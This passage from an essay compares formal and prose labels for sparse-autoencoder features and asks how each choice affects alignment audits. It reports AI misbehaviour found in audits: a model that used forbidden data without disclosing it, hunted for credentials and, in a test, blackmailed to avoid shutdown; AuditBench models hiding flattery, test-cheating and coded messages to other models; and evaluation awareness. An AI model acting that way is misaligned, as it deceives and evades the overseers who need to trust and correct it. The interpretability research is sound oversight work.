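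The mistakes in these cases are partly due to poor editing of the prose labels. "Forms of 'expect' followed by 'to'" is plain English and would probably have prevented the first mistake too. The study compared semantic regexes only with long prose labels, so it can't show how they compare with short ones.

Nine out of 12 is also weak evidence of an advantage. If each format were equally likely to win on every feature, semantic regexes would win at least nine times with probability

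(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 2¹² ≈ 0.07

and the reported nine include any ties. Only about six people read each label in each format, so one confused reader could change an average considerably. The score is lenient as well. It ignores the two weaker phrases, and a completely unrelated phrase does as well as a real near miss, because neither activates the feature. Boggust and colleagues wanted qualitative insight rather than a precise estimate, and they suggest larger studies.

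The study is better evidence that the notation is readable. Participants asked more questions about how to interpret the prose labels than the regexes. However, the conditions were favourable. All the participants work with language models, and many had probably used ordinary regular expressions. The survey repeated the key to the notation next to the questions, so nobody had to remember it. The researchers also chose features for which both labels were accurate, which excluded the long lists of alternatives that the explainer writes for some polysemantic features. Those lists are presumably much harder to read.

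### Simplicity and ease of reading

A language's simplicity class in PENS is a poor guide to how easily people learn it. Kuhn measures simplicity by the number of pages needed to define a language without assuming knowledge of any natural language, but English speakers already know most of a controlled English. First-order logic therefore ranks as simpler than Attempto Controlled English, although only Attempto is readable without training. Across Kuhn's 100 languages, the rank correlation between simplicity and naturalness is −0.76, so a language with a short definition will often be harder for English speakers to read.

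The effort of learning a restricted language also depends on the learner. The machinery company Caterpillar introduced its Fundamental English in 1971 for mechanics who spoke many different languages. It is close enough to ordinary English to fall in the lowest simplicity class. An English speaker could read it immediately, but a mechanic who spoke no English was supposed to take a 30-lesson course.

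Naturalness better predicts whether people can read a language without training. English speakers can understand the essence of an N4 language without instruction. They can understand much of an N3 language, though its sentences look odd to them, but they typically can't understand an N2 language intuitively. A semantic regex would presumably be N2, because brackets and words like "lexeme" dominate the English. Yet the participants managed well with a short key. Readers of a language in a low naturalness class therefore need some instruction, but a paragraph may be enough.

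Designers can also overrate how natural their own language is. In *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (2025), Xing, Liu and colleagues present CNL-P, a controlled language for writing instructions to language models. They class it as N4, although it has bracketed keywords such as DEFINE_PERSONA and variable and type declarations. Six people with no training rated prompts written in CNL-P and in two simpler templates. The four programmers strongly preferred CNL-P, but the two raters from education and business gave it lower marks for readability and needed more time to understand the types and variables. Six raters are very few, and they judged the prompts' quality instead of answering questions about them. Still, their reactions are a reason not to assume that a notation AI experts like will suit lawyers or policy staff.

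Kuhn's survey also summarises tests of older controlled languages. Two studies found that the aerospace industry's simplified English significantly improved comprehension, especially for complex texts and non-native speakers. Other studies found similar effects that were not statistically significant. One test found Attempto easier and faster to understand than a common notation for description logics, while experiments on Rabbit, a similar language, gave mixed results. Kuhn, who ran the Attempto test and helped develop the language, concludes that the benefit depends heavily on the subject, the users and the quality of the design. The survey reports these outcomes briefly and without sample sizes. The tests covered manuals and knowledge bases, whose readers usually know the subject better than anyone knows a newly found feature.

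### English words with fixed meanings

Readers can easily follow a sentence in a controlled language and still misunderstand it, because the language's designer may have given familiar words narrower meanings. In Caterpillar's language, "right" could only mean the opposite of left. One company's rules for technical writing allow "may" only for permission, so "the server may fail" breaks them. In a language for business rules, "A or B" includes the case where both are true, unless "but not both" follows.

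Readers could misunderstand "some" in feature labels. In the simplest logical fragments of English, "Some A is a B" means that at least one A is a B. The label "Some last-name activates the feature" is therefore true even if every last name activates it. Most English speakers would conclude that some last names don't, and an auditor might waste time looking for these exceptions.

A logical formula is harder to read but less likely to mislead in this way, because readers who don't know what ∃ means will notice that they don't. The controlled sentence gives no sign that "some" has a special meaning. Kuhn claims only that untrained readers will get the essence of statements in N4 languages, and for a label the details are often what matters. A website that displays labels could easily mark the words that have fixed meanings, as the language for business rules does by printing keywords such as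 "or" in their own colour and style.

### Why people need help with writing

People who write in a restricted language have to know what it forbids, but readers mostly don't. Caterpillar gave up its Fundamental English in 1982, partly because it couldn't enforce the rules in the documents its staff produced. Several rules were vague, such as "Avoid complicated past and future tenses." The language that replaced it came with software that checks each text and prompts the author to resolve ambiguous words.

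Other systems require almost no writing. In the program Drafter, the user starts with an incomplete sentence, such as "Schedule this event by applying this method", and fills each gap by choosing from the available options. The result is always grammatical, and the user only has to be able to read it.

This matters less for labels than for manuals, because a model can write the first draft. But people still correct labels. Boggust and colleagues note that even recent work on tracing a model's internal steps needed skilled people to relabel features by hand. A fill-in form would suit semantic regexes, since a person could choose "symbol" or "field" from a menu and type only the words inside.

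### Models learning an unfamiliar language

Models can follow a restricted language without explanation if it is close enough to English. Xing and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on six classification tasks, with instructions in CNL-P and in plain English. The models performed about as well with either, even without an explanation of CNL-P. The test was fairly easy because most of a CNL-P prompt is ordinary English phrases between the keywords.

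Writing is more demanding, and models made grammatical mistakes in semantic regexes. Boggust and colleagues worry that models' preference for ordinary language could become a barrier to structured labels, even though people can learn them. The best evidence on how well a model can learn a new notation comes from *NILE* (Kneisel, Schmellenkamp and colleagues, 2026), a computer science teaching project that invented a language for describing sets of strings. For example, HAS(=3, a) means "strings with three a's", and HAS(REP(=3, a)) means "strings with three consecutive a's". NILE can also compare counts, as in COUNT(b) ≥ COUNT(a), which semantic regexes and standard description logics cannot do.

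The model, gpt-oss-120b, had not been trained on NILE, and its prompt contained 62 examples but no formal definition. Students had written 2,040 descriptions in German, which the model translated into NILE. A translation counted as correct if it matched a plausible reading of the student's text. For comparison, the model also translated the descriptions into regular expressions or, for sets that need unlimited counting, standard formal grammars. The table shows the share of correct translations.

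| Exercises | NILE | Regular expressions or grammars |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, used to design the prompt | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| Regular, new | 96.8% | 82.7% |
| With counting, used to design the prompt | 98.0% | 72.7% |
| With counting, new | 71.0% | 54.0% |
| All | 92.2% | 80.0% |

The model therefore did better in NILE, which was new to it, than in notations from its training data. The comparison somewhat favours NILE, because the prompts for the older notations had at most ten examples. But it still shows that a model can write an unfamiliar formal language well.

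Many of the errors in the weakest NILE result came from the model putting two variables under one quantifier (a sign meaning "there is a number"), which NILE doesn't allow and the prompt's examples hadn't covered. After Kneisel and colleagues added two examples to the prompt, accuracy on those exercises rose from 71% to 86%. The explainer's prompt for semantic regexes has only four worked examples, so a longer one might well prevent some of the mistakes that Boggust and colleagues saw.

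NILE tests only part of what an explainer does. The students had already described the pattern in words, whereas an explainer has to find it in a list of passages. The strings also used only two or three letters, so NILE doesn't test judgments such as whether "Judge" is a political title. But the explainer for semantic regexes does have to translate its own prose into a pattern, and NILE suggests that models can do this step well.

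The model could compare descriptions in plain prose about as accurately as a program could compare formulas. When asked directly whether a student's description matched the correct one, the model was right 95.9% of the time. Translating the descriptions into NILE and comparing the formulas by program gave the right answer 95.6% of the time. However, the formulas can also show where two descriptions differ, such as when one leaves out the word "consecutive".

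A program also checks for errors more reliably than a model does. Xing and colleagues planted errors in 47 CNL-P prompts, and their checking program found all of them without false alarms. GPT-4o correctly identified and explained 36. The program's designers also chose the types of error, so its perfect score isn't surprising, but programs are good at checking small grammars.

### What a strict format costs a model

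Software can also prevent grammatical errors as the model writes. A language model produces text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. In constrained decoding, the software gives zero probability to every token that would break the grammar and scales up the other probabilities.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show when this is safe. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and has only the answer left to write. Let P be its probability of writing the correct answer without constraints, and let zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t of that answer. With constraints, the probability becomes

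P / (z₁ z₂ … z_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. Each z is at most 1, so the probability can't fall. If P is 0.40 and the model would break the grammar with probability 0.1 at each of two steps, the constraint raises it to 0.40 / 0.81 ≈ 0.49.

For a restricted label language, the proof's crucial assumption is that the grammar permits the correct answer. If a closed vocabulary has no concept for vertical rails, the correct label has zero probability, so the model has to write a wrong one. The guarantee also doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning, which Nguyen and colleagues say can help or hurt.

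Asking a model to answer in a particular format can lower its accuracy, even when nothing forces it to comply. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, gave ten models problems in maths, science and logic and asked for answers in formats such as JSON, a standard notation for data. In the six models with public weights, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format's grammar lowered it by another 1.6 points. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy from the request. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss.

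Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found much larger losses on 100 hard maths problems, using a long and detailed JSON template:

| Model | Free reasoning | JSON throughout | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku. Its loss in Fan's test may be because the template made its answers so long that many hit the length limit. On easy maths problems, none of the four models had a statistically significant loss. Formatting therefore seems to reduce performance most when the problem is already near the limit of what the model can do.

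GPT-4o-mini wrote and graded the labels in the semantic regex benchmark, so part of the gap between semantic regexes and prose could come from its trouble with formats. The rerun with GPT-4o doesn't rule this out, since GPT-4o lost 11 points in the table above. But the explainer wrote a short explanation before each pattern, which should have avoided much of the loss, and a label is far shorter than Fan's template. Current models usually reason before they answer, so they probably lose little by writing a semantic regex.

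Results for JSON may not carry over to an unfamiliar grammar. GPT-5.4 nano did well with enforced JSON, but its accuracy in maths fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML, another common format. Lee and colleagues think its training on structured output covered only JSON. Further training could help. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to work within a given grammar without examples of correct output. The method improved results by 9.8 points on average across three tasks and three model sizes.

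Enforcing a grammar can also hide failures. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models may give a wrong answer in a valid format. In XML, for example, GPT-5.4 nano filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a result. Readers can tell from a grammatical error that something went wrong, but a label forced to fit the grammar looks like any other. It would therefore be sensible to store the explainer's English explanation with the formal label, so that readers can check whether the two agree.

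## What each choice costs an alignment audit

In an alignment audit, an auditor uses feature labels to search for a concern such as deception, merge features that do the same job, form a hypothesis about the model, test it and report the result. No experiment reviewed here compares label languages on any of these five tasks. Boggust and colleagues suggest designing future languages to expose safety-relevant features, but their tests didn't include an audit, and the published audits described below all used prose. Any figure for how much a pattern language or a logic would hinder an auditor is therefore an estimate. Restrictions would probably help most with searching and merging, which involve thousands of labels, and much less with forming a hypothesis, where auditors have had the most trouble.

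### Searching for a concern

Suppose a dictionary has 65,000 features, 40 of which are relevant to deception. With prose labels, the auditor searches for words and phrases related to deception, while with formal labels, the auditor asks for every label that contains the concept Deception or a concept that falls under it.

| | Prose search | Structured query |
|---|---|---|
| Labels returned | 300 | 60 |
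| Relevant features found | 30 | 24 |
| Labels read per relevant feature | 300 / 30 = 10 | 60 / 24 = 2.5 |
| Relevant features missed | 40 − 30 = 10 | 40 − 24 = 16 |

The structured query saves the auditor from reading 240 labels but misses six more relevant features. Let r be the cost of reading one label and m the cost of missing one relevant feature. The prose search is the better choice if

300r + 10m < 60r + 16m

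which simplifies to m > 40r. If it takes a minute to read a label and glance at its examples, the prose search is worth the extra effort whenever a missed feature would cost more than 40 minutes of work. That is a low bar for an audit that helps decide whether to release a model.

An auditor who only wants a lead to follow up can manage with 24 features, and would find 240 irrelevant labels a real nuisance. Missed features matter far more when the auditor wants to conclude that something is absent. Anthropic gives an example in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). A user asked the model to help make test prompts more realistic, so that a model under evaluation wouldn't notice the test. Opus 4.6 refused, partly because it said this would undermine safety evaluations. That reason made little sense, and the researchers worried that it was a cover story. They found no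 active features for concealment, deception or false excuses at that point, apart from some that the user's request had already activated, and they took this as evidence that the refusal was sincere.

The strength of such evidence depends on how many of the relevant features the auditor knows about. Suppose that the auditor starts with a 20% suspicion of a cover story, that a cover story would activate exactly one of the 40 relevant features, each equally likely, and that an honest refusal would activate none. If none of the features on the auditor's list is active, the remaining probability of a cover story is

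prose search: (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 6%

structured query: (0.2 × 0.40) / (0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

The difference is modest and would shrink if a cover story activated several features at once, because the auditor would need to recognise only one of them.

A structured query could also find more than a prose search. If someone has stated that a false excuse is a kind of deception, the query returns features for false excuses, while a search for the word "deception" may not. But the query depends on those statements, and auditors often don't know in advance which concepts will matter. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes an episode in which the model was told not to read certain database records. It ran a database query that was too broad, saw the answer to its task by accident and submitted it without mentioning this. A "point of no return" feature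 fired as the model noted that it now had the data, and features related to avoiding suspicion fired later. A list of deception concepts drawn up in advance probably wouldn't include "point of no return". With a closed vocabulary, the explainer might have had to label that feature Decision or Event, and the label would have lost the revealing detail before anyone searched.

### When the label itself is wrong

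All of this assumes that the labels are accurate. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature first labeled as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. Further testing showed that it mainly responds to informal French. An auditor searching the labels for French would have missed it, and translating the first label into a pattern or a formula would have preserved the mistake.

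They had an AI agent revise labels like this one by testing them on new examples. A revised label beat the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the agent made up to four revisions per label, and with four, one of the revisions would come first 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good. The French example is therefore better evidence than these win rates that revision can help.

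Another remedy is to ignore features with bad labels. The detector in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses only features whose labels predict their activity with a rank correlation of at least 0.7. On one set of unfamiliar texts, this restriction left one version's F1 score unchanged at 92.2% but lowered another's from 88.9% to 80.9%. Auditors have less freedom to drop features, because the only feature connected with a hidden aim may have a poor label, while a detector can often use other features that carry the same signal.

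Auditors can also search by activation instead of by label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent runs the model on prompts that involve the concern and on prompts that don't. It then looks for features that are more active on the first set, discards small differences, and ranks the rest. A language model screens these candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them. Labels come in only at the end, when few enough features remain to study individually. But a feature can be more active during a behaviour without causing it. OpenAI makes this point on its alignment blog about comparing two related models, only one of which misbehaves. Its researchers found it impractical to run their full test on every feature, so they first selected those with the largest differences in activation. They warn that this may leave out the features that matter most, and propose selecting features by their estimated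 effect on the behaviour instead. An audit that relies more on such methods depends less on the label language.

### False alarms and AI auditors

Reading time matters less if the auditor is a language model. At 15 tokens per label, the labels for 65,000 features total just under a million tokens, which a model can read in batches. False alarms are still a problem because they can mislead an AI auditor.

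The best evidence for this comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An investigator agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. On the easiest models to audit, two extra tools lowered the agent's success rate. Summaries of automated test conversations reduced it by 5 percentage points. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas taken from the summaries. The other tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, reduced the success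 rate by 11 points, because the altered model often confessed to faults that it didn't have.

Neither tool used feature labels, but a list of 300 features, 270 of them irrelevant, could plausibly have the same effect. This is the strongest argument for a structured query in automated audits. The benefit of such a query might be temporary, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and current agents may be better at ignoring irrelevant leads.

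Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter their SAE labels. Their tool recorded the 50 most active features at each token of 50 prompts, and Haiku discarded features whose prose labels described something "low-level or syntactic". With semantic regexes, a program could do much of this filtering without a language model by dropping every feature whose label contains only symbols and lexemes. In one of the 14 hidden behaviours, the model slips messages, written as numerical character codes, into text it believes will train other models. A feature that fires on such codes would look syntactic, so either filter might well remove it.

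### Merging duplicates

An auditor who has found 30 relevant features may have found far fewer distinct concepts. Grouping the features by concept takes judgement when their labels are in prose. It is easier in a pattern language because more of the labels are identical. A logic can also place narrow labels under broader ones if someone has stated how their concepts are related.

Merging saves reading time, but it can hide the difference that explains a behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from the testing of Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. By tracing which features influenced the answer, the researchers found that the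 model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 91, from the model's own calculation, had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, from the tool's output.

If both features had the label [:field number:], a program would have merged them and lost the explanation. A semantic regex could distinguish them with [:field number ending in 91:], but the pattern language doesn't guarantee that it will. A logic whose closed vocabulary contained only Number couldn't distinguish them at all. Auditors can limit the damage by grouping matching labels on screen while keeping each feature's identity and examples, so that they can undo a bad merge.

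### Forming a hypothesis

SAE labels gave Sheshadri and colleagues' agent little benefit overall, but they did help with some models. Several models were sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found the scepticism in one of 16 runs with conversation alone and in eight of 16 with SAE labels. The labels mentioned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Other tools worked better on the same model. For example, the agent succeeded in 15 runs when a second language model wrote many opening phrases for the target model to continue.

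Another hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. The SAE found a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the truth, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. The label was clear, so a formal version would hardly have helped. The agent failed to infer from a feature about test formats that the model may be cheating on tests. No label language supplies that inference, and a logic program could make it only if someone had already written down the connection.

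Anthropic's hidden-objectives game, first run in 2025, is a harder test of the same ability. Researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden motive. They first trained it on invented documents that describe a study finding 52 biases shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such bias is a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An auditor wins by discovering the motive behind the odd behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams won. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, a single AI agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42%. The agents tended to fixate on their first hypotheses. Interpretability tools and a search engine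 for the training data were key to winning.

However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that agents could win with an SAE only if its training data included the invented documents. In their own version of the game, they used an SAE trained on general text, which had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. An auditor can't search for a feature the SAE lacks, whatever language the labels are in.

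### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues responded to such gaps by moving towards freer prose. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't label features. It takes the model's whole list of activations at one token and describes it in several short paragraphs. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns the activations h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns the text back into activations, R(z). Training makes the average of the following quantity as small as possible:

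‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction recovers:

1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing h̄, and a score of 1 is perfect. Their NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require z to be readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on ordinary English summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points or translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

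Agents did better with NLAs than with SAEs in the hidden-objectives game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs, while agents without an NLA found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's output described this as an example of known reward-model biases.

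This success for free prose doesn't show that prose labels are better than formal ones. The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the invented study. It also read all the activations at a token together, whereas an SAE splits them into separate features. The researchers also changed the earlier game's grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which may have favoured the NLA somewhat. A fair test of language would give two groups of agents the same SAE, with prose labels for one group and formal labels for the other.

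Free prose also takes a lot of computing. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so covering a transcript of 10,000 tokens takes five million tokens of description. That is about five times the length of all the labels for 65,000 features, which an explainer has to write only once. Training takes a lot of computing too. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 processors. Researchers therefore apply NLAs to samples, which can miss things. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers examined 50 random tokens in each of its answers for signs that it recognised the situation as a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. They found such signs less often than the model openly wrote about being tested. Labelled features take less computing, so researchers can monitor them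 much more widely. Anthropic watched features for evaluation awareness while training Opus 4.6, and one group of them fired for genuine reasons in about one in 1,000 training transcripts.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about a passage's theme were right more often than statements about its details, and statements repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming important findings by other means. A rigid format would allow fewer invented details, but it would also exclude the unexpected details that make NLAs useful. An early version of Opus 4.6, for instance, sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Well before the model began its answer, the NLA described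 the user as a native Russian speaker, which few people would have thought to include in a list of concepts. This description led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

### Counting things in free prose

To compare models or tests, auditors have to turn free descriptions into numbers, which means using fixed categories again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted references to foreign languages with simple word searches, and had a language model classify each description for evaluation awareness. They found it hard to separate descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness because GPQA is a well-known benchmark, but a reference to an Indian chemistry exam did not. The classifier agreed with two of the researchers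 on 97% of 186 descriptions. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations.

In its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic classified 7.6% of the model's turns as showing evaluation awareness and another 9.4% as ambiguous. Even if every other classification was correct, the true rate could be anywhere from 7.6% to 17%. A formal language would have forced the verbalizer to choose between categories at the start, which would have made the published rate look more exact. But some of the ambiguity may come from the model's activations rather than the English, and a forced choice would hide it.

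### Testing a hypothesis

A formal label makes it easier to design tests, because a program can change one part at a time. For [:field time:][:symbol p.m.:], it can test a time without "p.m." and "p.m." without a time. If the feature still fires on either, the missing part of the label is probably unnecessary. A formula in description logic works the same way, with one test for each condition joined by "and". For a prose label, a language model first has to work out what the conditions are. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent does this well enough to write 12 examples that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, so a formal label probably saves little work.

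Testing costs much more than labelling. *Automating interpretability with agents* puts the cost of having an agent write and test one feature's description at between $0.39 and $1.70. In the invented example, testing every feature returned would cost:

| Features tested | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Structured query | 60 | $23 to $102 |
| Prose search | 300 | $117 to $510 |
| Whole dictionary | 65,000 | $25,350 to $110,500 |

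Simple untested labels for the whole dictionary would cost about $13 at the rate that Paulo and colleagues reported. Narrowing the set of features before testing therefore saves a lot of money, but either search narrows it enough. The prose search costs $94 to $408 more, which is trivial compared with the harm from missing a problem in a model that millions of people will use.

The most important tests concern what a feature does, and a label in any language can be a poor guide to that. Anthropic studied an "unsafe and risky code" feature in Mythos Preview while the model was searching for passwords and other credentials it wasn't supposed to use. Suppressing the feature reduced this behaviour, as the label would suggest, and the model continued its task by ordinary means. But moderately amplifying the feature also reduced it, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and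 refused. The researchers think the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is wrong. An auditor who relied on the label would probably have expected amplification to make the model behave worse. A pattern for the text that activates the feature would have been no more help, and a formula such as ∃promotes.RiskyCode would have been wrong at that level of amplification.

### Reporting to other people

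Prose has its clearest advantage in reporting an audit's findings, because the final readers may be executives, regulators or the public, and most won't know any notation. A restricted language need not be much of a drawback, however, because a report discusses only a handful of features, and the auditor can translate their labels by hand. A key to the notation is useful only to readers who want to search the full set of labels themselves.

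The greater danger in reports is that readers can infer too much from a vivid prose label. When Mythos Preview reasoned that it had seen the forbidden answer by accident, Anthropic found active features related to rationalising theft and "just following orders". It took this as a sign that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. That may be right, and the verbalizer's descriptions of the same passage also suggested it. But such labels are usually based on texts in which the feature fires, such as passages where people excuse a theft. A feature could also fire because the model recognises that its situation resembles those passages, without regarding its own explanation as insincere. A semantic regex would look more like a description of text and less like a description of a motive, so it might make readers less quick to infer one.

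Anthropic's system cards reduce this danger by showing the label together with the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and the words it makes more likely. They often add the verbalizer's description of the same moment. Readers can then judge whether the label is fair, at least for the strongest activations.

### A formal label with a prose gloss

The system cards combine several kinds of evidence, and a label could do the same. In a mixed design, each feature has a formal label for programs, a prose gloss for people and a few examples for checking both. An entry might look like this (the feature is invented):

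| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Formal label | @{:context theft:}([:field excuse:]) |
| Gloss | people making excuses for something they have stolen |
| Fires on | "I only took what they owed me" |
| Does not fire on | "Sorry I'm late, the train broke down" |
| Effect on output | not tested |

Auditors could search and merge by formal label, read the gloss, and use the examples to catch mistakes. This design would add little work to labelling, because the process that produces semantic regexes already yields a short explanation and examples.

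The main weakness is that the formal label and the gloss can disagree. Suppose the gloss for this feature were "the model is making excuses for its own conduct". A search for features about the model's own behaviour would miss it, because the formal label mentions only theft and excuses. A search for theft would find it, but the auditor would then read a much stronger claim in the gloss. If nobody has decided which takes priority, two auditors could report different things about the same feature. Free text also gives a label's author more room to mislead.

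Neither version should win automatically, since both are guesses about the same recorded activations. An evaluator can apply each version to the same passages and flag the feature if the answers differ too often. How much this check reveals depends on who wrote the two versions. Suppose that each is right about 90% of passages. If their errors are independent, they disagree on

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

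of passages and are both wrong on only 1%, so the check catches nearly all the errors. If one explainer derived both from the same mistaken hypothesis, they could agree on every passage and both be wrong on 10%. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but agreement means little unless different models wrote the two versions from different samples of passages.

A program could also write the gloss from the formal label using fixed templates. It would turn [:field political title:][:field last name:] into "a last name directly after a political title". Such a gloss is in effect a controlled English version of the label, so readers don't need to learn the notation. It can't contradict the label, but it also can't add anything. Details that don't fit the grammar, such as "mostly in legal documents" or "weaker in French", would need a separate free-text note. Auditors could search these notes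 too, as long as the display marked them as comments on the label rather than part of its definition.
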